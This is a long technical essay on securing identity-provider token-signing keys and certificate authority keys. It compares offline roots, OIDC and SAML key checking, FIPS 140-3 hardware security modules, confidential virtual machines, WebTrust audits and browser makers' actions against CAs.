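Suppose a company has 5,000 staff who each use five applications over an eight-hour day, and each application needs a new token every hour. Each person then needs 40 tokens a day, so the identity provider makes 200,000 signatures a day. That is about 73 million a year, or 50 million counting only 250 working days. At the higher figure, the token-signing key signs about 18 million times as often as a root that signs four times a year. The real number of signatures could easily be several times higher or lower, especially if programs use the same identity provider, but the gap would still be very large.

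No quorum of people could approve those signatures. If three keyholders each spent 30 seconds on every token, approvals would take 5,000 hours a day, the full-time work of 625 people, or one in eight of the staff. The keyholders would also stop reading what they approved within the first hour, so their approval would become a formality.

An offline root key's signatures are also easier to audit. A year of them fits on one page, and an auditor can match each to a script and a video. Comparing an online key's 73 million signatures with sign-in records requires software, which will miss forgeries made with a stolen copy of the key.

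| | Public root key | Public issuing key | Token-signing key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | Mainly subordinate CAs' certificates | Website certificates | Statements about who has signed in |
| Signatures a year | About four in this example | Up to many millions | About 73 million in this example |
| Must a person command each one? | Yes, for certificates | No | No |
| Can it stay off between uses? | Yes | No | No |
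| What ends trust in it after a theft? | Software makers or administrators remove the root | The root revokes the subordinate CA | Each application stops accepting the key |

A token-signing key resembles an issuing key in daily use, so the rules for online CA systems suit it much better than those for roots. A company that tries to meet the root's standard for this key will fail, and may conclude that public practice has nothing to offer. The CA/Browser Forum's Baseline Requirements mandate multifactor authentication for every account that can directly cause a CA to issue a certificate. Version 2.0.5 of the Forum's network rules requires a CA to review all accounts with access every three months, remove a departing employee's access within 24 hours, begin responding to security alerts within 24 hours and commission a penetration test at least once a year. An identity provider could meet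 all of these requirements without slowing sign-ins.

As the last row of the table shows, a token-signing key differs from an issuing key in that it usually has no parent authority that can revoke it. Applications therefore trust it directly, much as browsers trust a root. It is as exposed as an issuing key and nearly as hard to replace as a root.

### Putting an offline root above the token signer

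The natural fix is to have an offline root key certify the token-signing key. The company would create the root, use it in a quarterly ceremony to certify the current token-signing key, and have every application check that certificate before accepting a token. If a thief stole the token-signing key, the company could certify another without reconfiguring any application. Applications would also reject a key that an administrator slipped into the identity provider's published file, because the root would not have signed it. This second benefit is more valuable, because good hardware alone does not protect against replacement credentials.

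All of this depends on what the applications check. Most workplace applications use one of two sign-on protocols, and with either one they normally don't check whether a higher key certified the token-signing key.

In OpenID Connect, the newer protocol, an administrator gives the application the identity provider's web address. The application fetches a configuration file from a standard location at that address, which gives the location of the current public keys. The application downloads those keys and trusts them because they came from the location in the file. Each key has a short identifier. When a token arrives, the application reads the identifier in the token's header, picks the matching key and checks the signature.

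A certificate chain protects the download in this process. The application connects over HTTPS, so it checks the identity provider's website certificate up to a public root, whose key the CA probably keeps offline. This check shows that the file came from the right domain, but not that anyone approved the keys in it, so if an intruder edits the file on the genuine server, it still passes. The key format has an optional field for a certificate chain, but ordinary applications generally ignore it and use the key without checking a chain.

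SAML, the older protocol, distributes the token-signing key inside a certificate, but that certificate is usually self-signed, and most applications treat it only as a container for the key. Some administrators upload the certificate to each application by hand, which engineers call pinning. Others give the application an address where it can fetch the identity provider's metadata, a file that includes the certificate. Some SAML software can check a chain above the certificate, but a company would have to find out which of its applications do so, and any application that skips the check will accept a forged token.

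An application with a pinned key ignores anything an intruder adds to the published file, but after a theft somebody has to change the key by hand. At ten minutes each, 300 applications would take 50 hours, during which the stolen key would still work at those not yet changed. An application that fetches its keys can drop the stolen one the next time it downloads the file, but it will accept an intruder's key just as quickly. Pinning is safer for a few very sensitive applications whose administrators have rehearsed the change. Fetching is probably better for hundreds of ordinary ones, provided that very few people can edit the file.

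A hosted identity provider makes the repair harder still, because the provider usually creates and replaces the keys. Some providers let a customer upload its own SAML signing certificate, which the customer's CA could have signed, but this achieves little as long as the applications check only the key.

Some systems do place a parent above the token signer. In the SAML federations that let university staff and students use other members' services, an operator signs a file listing the keys of every member's identity provider, and members' software checks the signature before using the file. The operator could keep its key offline if the file changed rarely enough. OpenID Federation, an extension of OpenID Connect, lets applications check a chain of signed statements up to a common anchor. Italy's national digital identity scheme uses it, but few ordinary workplace applications support it.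 A company can add a similar check to applications it writes itself, or to a gateway it places in front of others, but it cannot make an outside payroll service check for the company's root.

Even where an offline parent key works, a thief could use a stolen token-signing key immediately, and could continue until its certificate expired or the applications received notice that it had been revoked. The parent key makes it easier to replace the token-signing key and harder to add unauthorised keys, but the token-signing key would still need its own protection.

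### Where two levels already work

Internal CAs use the same certificate format as public ones, so an offline root is a standard design for them. Microsoft's *Offline Root Certification Authority (CA)* explains that many organisations with internal CAs keep the root offline because compromising it would also compromise every certificate issued under it. A server presents its own certificate along with the subordinate CA's, and the client checks the signatures on both, up to the root.

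Revocation is the weak point because many programs that check the signatures never fetch a revocation list unless someone configures them to. Those programs will accept certificates signed with a stolen issuing key until the subordinate CA's own certificate expires, which may be years away. Shorter-lived subordinate certificates limit this period without any change to the programs. Suppose a company has three subordinate CAs, for staff, devices and workloads, and gives each one a new key and a six-month certificate every quarter. A stolen issuing key would then be useless everywhere within six months. The root would sign 12 certificates and four revocation lists a year, still few enough for people to check each one.

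Workload identity, which lets running programs prove to one another what they are, can work in the same way, though it often needs a third level. SPIFFE is an open standard for workload identity, and SPIRE is the most common software that implements it. By default, SPIRE gives each program a certificate that lasts one hour and renews its own signing certificate every day or so. An offline root could not take part in a daily renewal, so the company needs an online intermediate CA between the root and SPIRE. The root certifies the intermediate CA every few months, and the intermediate CA certifies SPIRE's keys as they change.

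SPIFFE also offers signed tokens, which programs check directly against a list of trusted keys with no chain above them. A workload system can therefore have an offline root for its certificates but none for its tokens. A company that reports having an offline root for workload identity may have one only for its certificates, even if its programs also accept tokens.

Some internal CAs have only one level. OpenSSH, the software that engineers commonly use to log in to servers, has its own certificate format, which does not allow chains. Each server keeps a list of the CA keys it trusts, and a key on that list must sign users' certificates directly. If engineers receive a new certificate every morning, that key has to be online, and a thief who copies it can log in as any engineer until someone removes it from every server's list. Such a company may well have an offline root for its websites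 and laptops but none above the key that controls access to its servers.

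## Validated hardware and what it does not prevent

A signing key that has to stay online cannot sit in a safe, so its main protection against theft is the hardware that holds it. Public CAs must keep all their private keys, online and offline, in equipment that an independent evaluator has examined. This equipment makes a key very hard to copy, but it does much less to stop an intruder from using the key in place, and it can make the accidental loss of a key permanent.

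### What a validation certifies

To sign a token, an identity provider's server sends a hash of the token and the name of a key to a hardware security module (HSM), which returns the signature. The private key never enters the server's memory.

Buyers cannot easily check a cryptographic module's security themselves, so the US and Canadian governments run a joint validation programme. It uses the US standard FIPS 140, and the current version is FIPS 140-3, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). A manufacturer has an accredited laboratory test its product, and the programme reviews the results before issuing a certificate. The standard applies to federal agencies, and private companies may adopt it.

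Each certificate covers a particular version of a hardware or software module, usually in a particular mode. One entry in NIST's online register, *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), is for a software library for the Go programming language. The certificate runs until 12 November 2031, applies to the library only "when operated in approved mode", and gives no assurance about the strength of keys loaded from outside. A similar problem arises with any HSM if a company generates a key on an ordinary laptop and then imports it, because somebody may already have a copy.

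Approved mode restricts a module to the algorithms and settings that the laboratory tested. An anonymous sales engineer at a large HSM maker claimed that over 90% of customers who buy FIPS-enabled HSMs switch this mode off (808bits, *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it*, 2026). This is one person's estimate, but a company should still check the setting on its own HSMs, because the certificate does not cover a device running in another mode.

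NIST's standard states that conformance "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure". NIST's *Validated Modules* also states that the programme does not assess a module's supply chain or its suppliers' reputation and ownership.

### The four levels

FIPS 140-3 has four security levels. The table draws on a summary by atsec (2019), a testing company.

| Level | Physical protection | Who can operate it | How people may carry keys in or out |
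|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | Separate roles, with no required login | Unencrypted |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering | People who prove their role or identity | Unencrypted |
| 3 | A strong case that detects and responds when someone opens it | People who prove their individual identity | Encrypted, through a trusted channel or by split knowledge |
| 4 | Detection and response around the whole device, and protection against induced faults | People who pass multifactor authentication | As at Level 3 |

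Software on an ordinary computer can reach Level 2 at most. Level 3 differs from it in three ways that matter for signing keys.

At Level 2, a broken seal shows that somebody has opened the case, but by then the thief may have the key. At Level 3, circuits erase unencrypted keys when someone removes a cover, according to NIST's *Revised Draft FIPS 140-3* (2009), a retired draft that explains the levels more plainly than the final standard. A Level 3 case must also make it hard to push a probe through the ventilation slits.

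Level 3 requires the HSM to identify each operator. At Level 2, five administrators could share one password, and the log would not show which of them had exported a key. However, Level 3 does not require a quorum. A validated HSM may let one identified administrator do everything, so the owner has to configure multi-person control.

Level 3 requires that keys people carry in or out of the HSM by hand be unreadable on the way, but it does not prevent a key from leaving. If an administrator can export the signing key encrypted under a second key that he knows, he can decrypt the copy at home, even though the export met the Level 3 rule. The owner should therefore make the signing key non-exportable, or allow it to leave only for a backup HSM and only with a quorum's approval.

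### What public CAs must use

Section 6.2.7 of the CA/Browser Forum's Baseline Requirements, in the June 2026 text, requires a CA to protect its private key in a system or device validated either to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-2 or the newer FIPS 140-3, or under an appropriate Common Criteria evaluation at EAL 4 or higher.

Common Criteria is an international evaluation scheme with evaluation assurance levels (EALs) from 1 to 7. A high EAL means that the laboratory examined the product more thoroughly, not that the product is more secure. In *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026), Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University explains that the laboratory tests a defined configuration against security claims written by the vendor. A vendor could get a certificate for claims that leave out key theft. The Forum guards against this by accepting only evaluations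 that include requirements to protect the private key against known threats.

The FIPS 140-2 option became more awkward in September 2026. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* set 21 September as the last day for active FIPS 140-2 certificates, and *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) reported that they moved to historical status that day. Under NIST's policy, federal agencies should not put modules with historical certificates in new systems, but they can buy them for existing systems and decide for themselves whether to keep using them. However, nobody may cite a revoked certificate as evidence of compliance.

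Section 6.2.7 requires a device that "has been validated" and does not mention the certificate's current status. On a plain reading, a CA can keep its root key in an HSM with a historical FIPS 140-2 Level 3 certificate, and could even buy another such HSM. A CA choosing new equipment should probably still prefer FIPS 140-3, since a browser maker could require it long before the HSM wears out. The technical gain is modest, as NIST describes few major technical changes between the versions. The main change concerns requirements about attacks that recover a key without opening the case, for example by measuring power use.

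Companies that rent HSMs from a cloud provider depend on the provider's timetable. In July 2026, FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, counted 614 modules that had finished validation, 285 under review and 234 in laboratory testing. It lets providers change to a module that already has a FIPS 140-3 certificate, stay on one whose certificate is historical, or move early to a version still awaiting approval. Providers that take either of the last two options must track it as an open vulnerability. A private customer can reasonably accept any of the three, but it should get the certificate number and firmware version from the provider and check them against NIST's register.

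The queue also limits a company that wants its internal root to survive quantum computers, which could one day work out private keys from today's common public keys. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) found that 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records covered at least one of two leading quantum-resistant algorithms, and only six of the 23 were for HSMs. OpenSSL, a widely used software library, received a certificate for these algorithms about 19 months after releasing them. A company that creates a 20-year root now may have to choose from a short list of HSMs or plan to replace the root early.

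### Copying, misuse and loss

An HSM is most effective against copying, since even an administrator with full control of the signing server cannot extract the key. *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code*, a post on Hurst's blog Unmitigated Risk, is mostly critical of validation but credits HSMs with keeping keys away from the application and operating system, and with forcing owners to think hard about how they handle a key.

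A validated hardware module protects only the copy of the private key inside it. Under the Baseline Requirements, CAs must protect any copy outside the module with physical security, encryption or both. The safety of an encrypted backup depends on how well its decryption key is protected.

An HSM alone does little to prevent misuse of its keys. It receives a hash, which for most signatures is 32 bytes of apparently random data, so it cannot distinguish a forged sign-in in the name of the head of finance from a real one. The intruder at DigiNotar in 2011 obtained false certificates without needing to copy any keys from the company's HSMs.

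An intruder who can use a token-signing key can prepare tokens that will work after the company has removed the intruder, because whoever writes a token also chooses its dates. Suppose that applications reject any token valid for more than an hour, and that the HSM can sign 1,000 times a second. The intruder can prepare a separate token for every hour of the coming year, 8,760 in all, in about nine seconds. After an intruder has had free use of a token-signing key, the company should therefore replace the key, even if it can prove from the logs that the key never left the HSM.

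HSMs increase the danger of losing keys. A circuit that erases keys when a thief opens the case may also erase them after a rough delivery or a battery failure. If the HSM held the only copy of a key, nobody can recover it, not even the manufacturer. Suppose, for illustration, that an HSM has a 3% chance of failing each year. A single HSM then has a 26% chance of losing its keys within ten years. If the company keeps the same keys on two HSMs and never checks them, the chance that both fail in that time is 6.9%. If it tests both every year and replaces a failed one, the chance of losing the keys drops to about 0.9%. These figures assume independent failures, so the two HSMs should be at different sites. The Baseline Requirements require CAs' continuity plans to provide for storing a secure cryptographic device and its activation materials at an alternate location.

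An internal root that lasts 20 years will also outlast its HSM, and FIPS certificates stay active for only about five years, so the company will have to move the key to newer hardware several times. Making the key impossible to move would protect it from theft, but the company would eventually lose it. Backups often work only with the same manufacturer's devices, so the company should find out before the first ceremony how it could move the key to another manufacturer's devices.

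### Narrowing misuse

Four measures make it harder to misuse a key inside an HSM. All of them work better for a root key than for a busy token-signing key.

An HSM can require a quorum to activate it. A root's HSM is active only during a ceremony, so an intruder has perhaps two hours to act, with witnesses in the room. An online HSM may stay active for months after a quorum starts it. The quorum then stops a thief from starting a stolen HSM elsewhere, but it does not stop an intruder on the signing server. If every restart requires a quorum, an overnight power cut could also block sign-ins until three people arrive, unless another site takes over. On an online HSM, a quorum is more useful for rare administrative commands, such as exporting a key or giving another server permission to sign.

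The owner can also limit what the key may sign. Some HSMs can run the owner's own code inside the case. The server then sends the whole token instead of a hash, and the code can reject any token that lasts over an hour or does not start at the current time, which would stop the intruder from stockpiling tokens for later use. The code still cannot verify that the head of finance signed in unless it also checks the response from her security key, using a list of staff keys that the intruder cannot edit. Every extra check adds code that may have flaws, and custom code may take the HSM outside its validated configuration. A root CA can set a simpler limit by marking a subordinate CA's certificate so that relying parties will reject any further CA that the subordinate tries to create.

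Rate limits help very little with tokens. The company in the earlier example signs 200,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or about seven a second. A cap of 50 a second leaves room for the morning rush, but an intruder could still sign a year's worth of tokens for one user in three minutes. A cap on a root key can be nearly exact. If a quarterly ceremony should produce three certificates and one revocation list, the keyholders can authorise exactly four signatures. A tampered ceremony computer could not then obtain a fifth, and if it substituted a false certificate for a real one, the participants would find the real one missing.

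Logs do not prevent misuse, but they can reveal it if the intruder cannot edit them. The HSM, or a separate device in front of it, can record the hash of every token it signs and send the record to a system that the signing server's administrators do not control. Software on that system then checks that each hash matches a genuine sign-in. An intruder who controls the identity provider can invent sign-in records, so some of the evidence should come from elsewhere, such as employees' devices. The log can also expose a copied key, because if an application accepts a token whose hash is not in the log, somebody signed it outside the HSM. For this check, applications must report the tokens they receive. A company can arrange that for its own software, but often not for an outside payroll service.

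### Confidential virtual machines

An HSM protects the key, but the software that decides what to sign still runs on an ordinary server. A confidential virtual machine protects both the key and that software to some degree. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a physical computer, called the host, with other virtual machines. Normally, whoever controls the host can read everything in the virtual machine's memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts that memory and blocks the host from reading it.

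The owner also needs to know which software is running inside the virtual machine. When the machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads and signs a report containing the hash, a step called attestation. A separate key service compares the hash with an approved value and releases the signing key only if they match, so an intruder who alters the signing software before it starts does not get the key.

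But once the key arrives, it sits unencrypted in the virtual machine's own memory, and a flaw in the signing software may let an intruder read it. A company can avoid this by leaving the key in an HSM that accepts requests only from an attested virtual machine. Microsoft uses both techniques for its token signing.

| Attacker | HSM with an ordinary signing server | Key and software in a confidential virtual machine | Confidential virtual machine that sends requests to an HSM |
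|---|---|---|---|
| Controls the cloud host | Can misuse the key | Can do neither, barring a processor flaw | Can do neither, barring a processor flaw |
| Exploits a flaw in the signing software | Can misuse the key | Can misuse it and probably copy it | Can misuse the key |
| Gets a malicious update approved | Can misuse the key | Can misuse and copy it | Can misuse the key |
| Has physical access to the server | Can probably misuse the key | May be able to copy it | May be able to misuse it |

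In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secrets from confidential virtual machines on current Intel and AMD server processors. The attack uses a device that costs under $1,000 and sits between the processor and its memory. Installing it requires physical access to the machine, so a company that rents servers relies on the cloud provider's physical security. Unlike an ordinary server, a Level 3 HSM has a case built to resist such attacks.

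As the third row shows, in both designs that use attestation, anyone who can change the approved hash can install software that signs anything. That permission therefore belongs among the replacement credentials in a company's list of identity roots. The hash changes perhaps every few weeks, rarely enough for two or three people to review each change.

### Flaws in validated products

A laboratory examines a product for a limited time, but attackers can keep studying it for as long as it remains in use. Bakhtina told Zorz that in her team's 2024 analysis, about six in ten of the vulnerabilities matched to certified products other than smartcards became public after certification.

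The best-known example is the ROCA vulnerability, which researchers led by a group at Masaryk University disclosed in October 2017. The German chipmaker Infineon had supplied certified chips whose software built RSA keys from prime numbers with too little randomness. Anyone with the public key could compute the private key without touching the chip, so tamper protection did not help. The estimated cost was tens of thousands of dollars for a common key size. In November 2017, Estonia suspended the certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards until their holders could update them. The Baseline Requirements still require CAs to reject customers' keys that have this weakness.

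808bits lists three more cases that affected validated modules:

- In June 2019 Yubico, which makes security keys, disclosed a flaw in its FIPS-validated series. The self-tests that FIPS requires left predictable data behind, which weakened the first random numbers after each start. Yubico's consumer model did not have the flaw. The company replaced the affected keys.
- In September 2024 the French firm NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, a way to recover a private key by measuring an Infineon chip's electromagnetic emissions while it signs. The attacker needs to hold the device and have specialised equipment. Owners of affected Yubico keys could not update them and had to buy new ones or accept the risk.
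- Dual_EC_DRBG was a random number generator that NIST itself had approved. NIST withdrew it in 2014, after press reports that the US National Security Agency had planted a weakness in it. A module could implement it perfectly, pass every test and still produce guessable keys.

These cases mostly concern small chips, but full-sized HSMs have had serious flaws too. In 2019 two researchers at Ledger, a cryptocurrency wallet maker, showed that they could extract every key from one commercial HSM without logging in, by sending it malformed commands. The manufacturer issued new firmware.

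Such flaws usually lie in the ordinary code around the cryptography, and the certificate may not cover all of it. *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins*, another of Hurst's posts on Unmitigated Risk, gives the example of U-Boot, the start-up software in several validated modules. In 2026 the security firm Binarly, which Hurst advises, found flaws in how U-Boot checks the signature on the firmware it loads. The public records do not show whether those modules contain the flawed code or whether an attacker could reach it. Customers cannot easily check, because manufacturers rarely publish HSM firmware and often encrypt it.

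Validation can also slow repairs. Of 415 FIPS 140-3 modules that Hurst examined, 324 (78%) had no recorded public update after their first validation. That figure overstates how many were neglected, because some were too new to need an update and manufacturers may have shipped fixes that the register does not show. But manufacturers do have a reason to delay fixes. Peter Hesse, commenting on Unmitigated Risk, blames the rules, which make a manufacturer that changes the code pay for another validation and wait a year or more. Until that validation finishes, the owner of a flawed HSM has to choose between firmware with a current certificate and firmware with the fix. No outside rule requires a private company to keep its internal keys on certified firmware, so it can normally install the fix before the new certificate is issued, after checking that its backups will restore on the new version.

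## Independent audits and who enforces them

Public CAs pay outside auditors to check every year on matters a FIPS certificate doesn't cover, such as whether the HSM's owner left approved mode on or keeps the smartcards in the same safe as the backups. The CAs publish the auditors' reports. Auditors cannot stop a CA from operating, but browser makers effectively can, and they have acted against several CAs since 2024, mostly for reasons unrelated to how those CAs kept their keys.

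### Assertion, tests and opinion

In a WebTrust audit, the CA's managers first sign an assertion that, over a stated period, the CA disclosed its practices, followed them and maintained effective controls over its keys, certificates and systems. The auditor then gathers evidence and gives an opinion on whether the assertion is fairly stated.

BDO's *Report of the Independent Accountant* is a complete example of an independent audit report. BDO, an accounting firm, examined CertiPath, a Virginia company that runs a bridge CA. A bridge CA lets organisations with separate CAs accept one another's certificates. The examination covered the year to 31 August 2024, and BDO concluded that management's assertions were "fairly stated, in all material respects".

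Such a report uses "reasonable assurance" in two ways. The managers claim that their controls give reasonable assurance that, for example, only authorised people can reach the CA's systems. The auditor then plans the work to get reasonable assurance that the managers' claim is fair. In both cases, the term means a high degree of confidence, but not certainty. BDO warns that people make mistakes and get around controls, that controls may fail to prevent or detect unauthorised access, and that controls that work today may stop working later. An auditor can therefore give a clean opinion even if there has been a theft that nobody noticed.

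An auditor can measure a CA against CPA Canada's *WebTrust Principles and Criteria for Certification Authorities* (2019), which is based largely on the international standard ISO 21188. The criteria cover the CA's published practices, the integrity of its keys and certificates, and its working environment, including staff and buildings. They apply to a key's whole life, including its transport between sites, its migration to new hardware and the destruction of every copy.

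Much of the audit checks whether a CA follows its own practice documents, so a CA that commits to less is held to less. Public website CAs must therefore also pass WebTrust audits against the Baseline Requirements and the network security rules. BDO audited CertiPath, which does not need to be on browsers' lists of trusted CAs, against the general criteria only.

The main alternative is a European standard, ETSI EN 319 411-1. Under it, an accredited assessment body checks whether the CA conforms to the standard, rather than an accountant giving an opinion on management's claim. Google Chrome accepts ETSI audits only at its discretion, according to its *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026).

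### A day, a date or a year

Auditors can examine a key on the day it is created, check a CA's arrangements on a single date, or check them over many months. Schellman's *Why Private Certification Authorities Need WebTrust Assessments* describes the last two types of audit and a readiness assessment, in which auditors look for gaps before the formal audit but do not analyse the evidence for conformity.

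| Report | What the auditor examines | What can still go wrong unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony report | The creation of a particular key | Anything that happens to the key afterwards |
| Point-in-time audit | Whether the controls are well designed on one date | Staff ignore the controls for the rest of the year |
| Period audit | The design of the controls, plus a sample of records from the whole period | Lapses outside the sample, and lapses that left no record |

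Suppose a CA's staff open the safe 200 times a year and the auditor checks the records of 25 openings, chosen at random. If one person opened it alone on one occasion, the auditor has a 12.5% chance of picking that record. If it happened ten times, the chance of picking at least one rises to about 75%. A period audit is therefore good at finding repeated violations but is likely to miss a single one, which is all a thief needs. An offline root that signs four times a year avoids this sampling problem because the auditor can examine every use.

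### What section 8 requires

Section 8 of the CA/Browser Forum's Baseline Requirements, in the June 2026 text, requires audits to cover the whole time a CA issues certificates, in consecutive periods of at most a year. So a CA cannot skip a bad year, or have an audit only when it applies to join a browser's list.

A CA may choose a WebTrust or an ETSI EN 319 411-1 audit. A government CA may use another scheme if its own policy requires one, as long as the audit covers everything in WebTrust or ETSI, or uses comparable criteria that the public can read. The auditor must be independent of the CA and competent in both security and auditing. A WebTrust auditor needs a WebTrust licence, and an ETSI auditor needs accreditation. All auditors except internal government auditors must carry at least $1 million in professional liability insurance.

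The CA must publish the audit report within three months of the end of the audit period, so an event on the first day of a 12-month period may not appear in a public report for 15 months. If the report is late, the auditor must sign a letter explaining why. The report must list the fingerprint of every root and subordinate CA certificate that the auditor covered, so a browser maker can check whether the CA left one out.

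Between audits, the CA must check its own work every quarter by reviewing a random sample of at least 3% of the certificates issued since the last sample, or one certificate if that is more. This catches systematic errors, but a single false certificate has only about a 3% chance of landing in the sample, and no chance if an intruder kept it out of the database the CA samples from.

The Forum's rulebook requires an audit but sets no penalty for failing one, since its section on "Actions taken as a result of deficiency" is empty. Browser makers set penalties in their own policies.

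### Parked keys

A CA often generates a key long before using it. The rules may require an auditor when the CA generates a key but not when it creates the certificate, so it makes sense to generate several keys while the auditor is present and keep some for later. Browser makers call the keys kept for later "parked keys".

For years, auditors could witness the generation of a root key and then not check how it was protected. Wilson (2024), in *MRSP 3.0*, a discussion of rules for CAs in Mozilla's Firefox browser, wrote that an auditor's key generation report is "likely useless" if nobody protects the keys afterwards. For example, a CA might generate a root key in 2025, leave its HSM in an unlocked cupboard for a month in 2026 and create the root certificate in 2027. The ceremony report would be accurate, and every audit after 2027 might be clean, but a thief who copied the key during that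 month could use it for as long as browsers trust the root.

Mozilla now requires unbroken period audits of a key from its generation until Mozilla stops trusting it. For audit periods beginning after 15 March 2025, auditors' annual reports must also identify parked keys, according to Mozilla's *CA/Root Store Policy Archive*. The current policy, in force since 1 July 2026, requires the report to identify each parked key by a hash of its public key. When a certificate for that key appears years later, anyone can hash the public key inside it and look for the same value in each annual report, while the private key remains secret. *WebTrust for CA Update* (Crawford and Dubko, 2025) says that auditors can put this information in a separate report or an appendix to the main one, but that browser makers prefer it in the main report.

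Chrome has a similar rule for CAs that want to join its list. If a CA generated the key and created the root certificate on a later day, a qualified auditor must attest that the CA protected the key in between.

A Swiss CA's representative asked Wilson whether a CA could repair a gap afterwards or had to discard the key. Wilson answered that Mozilla might consider individual cases, but would treat the key as compromised if the gap was unjustified or part of a security lapse. A CA asking for an exception would need an independent auditor's report on the gap and a public explanation of why it occurred, which controls protected the key during it, and how the CA would prevent another.

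Most keys with a gap in their records are probably fine, but nobody can prove that a particular one is, and a new key costs a CA far less than a stolen root would cost everyone else. Continuous coverage need not be very expensive either. *MRSP 3.1* (Wilson, 2026) explains that a key generated inside an already audited environment can wait for the next annual report if the controls have not materially changed.

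The same reasoning applies to a company that generates a spare internal root key during a ceremony and puts it in a safe. If nobody records who opened the safe, the company will not know whether the spare is still secret when it needs it, probably just after losing confidence in the first key.

### Browser makers enforce the rules

Relying parties seldom read audit reports. Browsers accept or reject certificates for them, so they depend on the people who maintain each browser's list of trusted roots to protect them. Chrome's policy allows its maintainers to remove a root, limit which of the root's certificates Chrome accepts, or demand an extra audit. Mozilla may refuse an auditor who meets the CA/Browser Forum's qualifications, accept one who does not, or make a CA pay for a second audit by a different firm.

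Removing a root immediately would break every website that uses it, so Chrome usually sets a cut-off date instead. Public logs put a timestamp on website certificates, and Chrome can reject those with a timestamp after the cut-off while accepting older ones until they expire. This gives websites time to change to another CA, but makes the root almost useless to the CA's new customers.

Chrome did this to Entrust, one of the best-known CAs. Entrust had issued thousands of certificates that omitted a required field, then missed deadlines for revoking them. Google complained of repeated compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. Dickson (2024) announced the decision on 27 June 2024 in *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, calling it firm but encouraging the company to "demonstrate genuine change" and perhaps regain trust.

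On 30 May 2025, Google announced that Chrome would also distrust Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom and Hungary's Netlock. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) refers to its policy that a CA's value to Chrome's users must exceed the risk of including it, and says that Google expects CAs to demonstrably improve after incidents. SecurityWeek's *Chrome to Distrust Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock Certificates* (2025) gives "patterns of concerning behavior" as the reason and 31 July 2025 as the cut-off.

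Two cases in 2026 came from a rule that roots on Chrome's list must serve only websites, not email or document signing as well. DigiCert told customers in *Google Chrome Root Removal* (2026) that Chrome would remove three DigiCert roots on 1 July. In the other case, an incident report from the Spanish CA Firmaprofesional (clopez, *Firmaprofesional*, 2026) lists seven subordinate CA certificates that broke the rule, although none of those CAs had issued a website certificate. Firmaprofesional had twice told Chrome that it intended to comply, but it never turned its plans into a schedule that met the deadline.

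The eMudhra case, in October 2026, is the only one of these that began with keys.

| CA | What Chrome did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Entrust | Stopped accepting certificates logged after 11 November 2024 | Issuance errors and conduct |
| Chunghwa Telecom | Stopped accepting certificates issued after 31 July 2025 | Conduct |
| Netlock | Stopped accepting certificates issued after 31 July 2025 | Conduct |
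| DigiCert | Set 1 July 2026 for the removal of three roots | Roots not dedicated to websites |
| Firmaprofesional | Set a cut-off of 30 September 2026 | Root not dedicated to websites |
| eMudhra | Removed one root and announced restrictions on another | Guessable keys and unconvincing answers about key handling |

One in six is a small share, and the eMudhra case involved poor key generation, with no known theft. Mozilla's routine changes are consistent with this. *March 2026 Mozilla News* (Wilson, 2026) lists 33 planned changes to Mozilla's list, including 13 complete removals of roots. *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)* (2026) attributes them largely to retiring old roots and separating website roots from email roots.

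### What the incident counts can show

The best-known academic count is now dated. *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*, by Serrano, Hadan and Camp, collected more than 1,300 reported cases and classified 379 of them in 2019. Sectigo, itself a CA, gives some of the proportions in its podcast *New TLS Certificate Incident Research*. Known rogue certificates accounted for 3.17% of incidents, which works out at 12 of the 379, and possible rogue certificates for 4.75%, or 18. Keys that were too short made up another 4.75%, and outdated hash algorithms nearly 4%. *PKI Incident Reporting Trends*, by Abbott, Blasio and colleagues (2025), drew on 597 reports in Mozilla's public tracker, but its data is also dated, with incidents ending in 2021.

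More recent figures come from Wilson, who counted 75 incidents by type in March 2026.

| Type of incident | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Audit finding | 19 | 25% |
| Certificates issued wrongly, all kinds | 17 | 23% |
| Failure to disclose something | 14 | 19% |
| Policy failure | 9 | 12% |
| Revocation delays and faulty status services | 9 | 12% |
| Late or failed audits | 2 | 3% |
| Uncategorised | 5 | 7% |

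None of these categories is for key custody. A CA that mishandled its smartcards would probably appear under "audit finding", if at all.

The figures show how CAs usually get into trouble with browser makers. They don't show that CAs rarely mishandle keys, and there seems to be no better data on how often a CA leaves a root key unprotected. Researchers can run software over public certificate logs and find a missing field within hours, but they cannot look inside a safe. The eMudhra keys were discovered because their weakness was visible from the public half of each key. If someone had copied well-made keys instead, the certificates would have looked perfect.

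### Do auditors certify paperwork?

Critics of audits have a good deal of evidence. The CA chooses and pays its auditor, and it can sell certificates only while its audit reports stay acceptable. Serrano and colleagues describe a similar problem with CAs, which earn money by selling certificates while other people bear much of the harm from a bad one. Accountants also help write the audit criteria. Crawford, who co-chaired the WebTrust task force in 2025, works at BDO, and the other members came from firms including Deloitte, EY and KPMG. This may be unavoidable, since the people who best understand such audits tend to sell them, but it is a reason to want someone with different interests to read the reports.

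Clean reports also reveal little. BDO's opinion on CertiPath fills about three pages and describes no individual test. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) acknowledges that traditional reports give only limited visibility into the controls and testing behind their conclusions. The documents that auditors compare with practice can also lack detail. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *2026-03-11 Minutes of the Forum F2F Meeting 67* (2026), Apple's representative, Dustin Hollenback, complained that many CAs write that they comply with the Baseline Requirements without explaining how.

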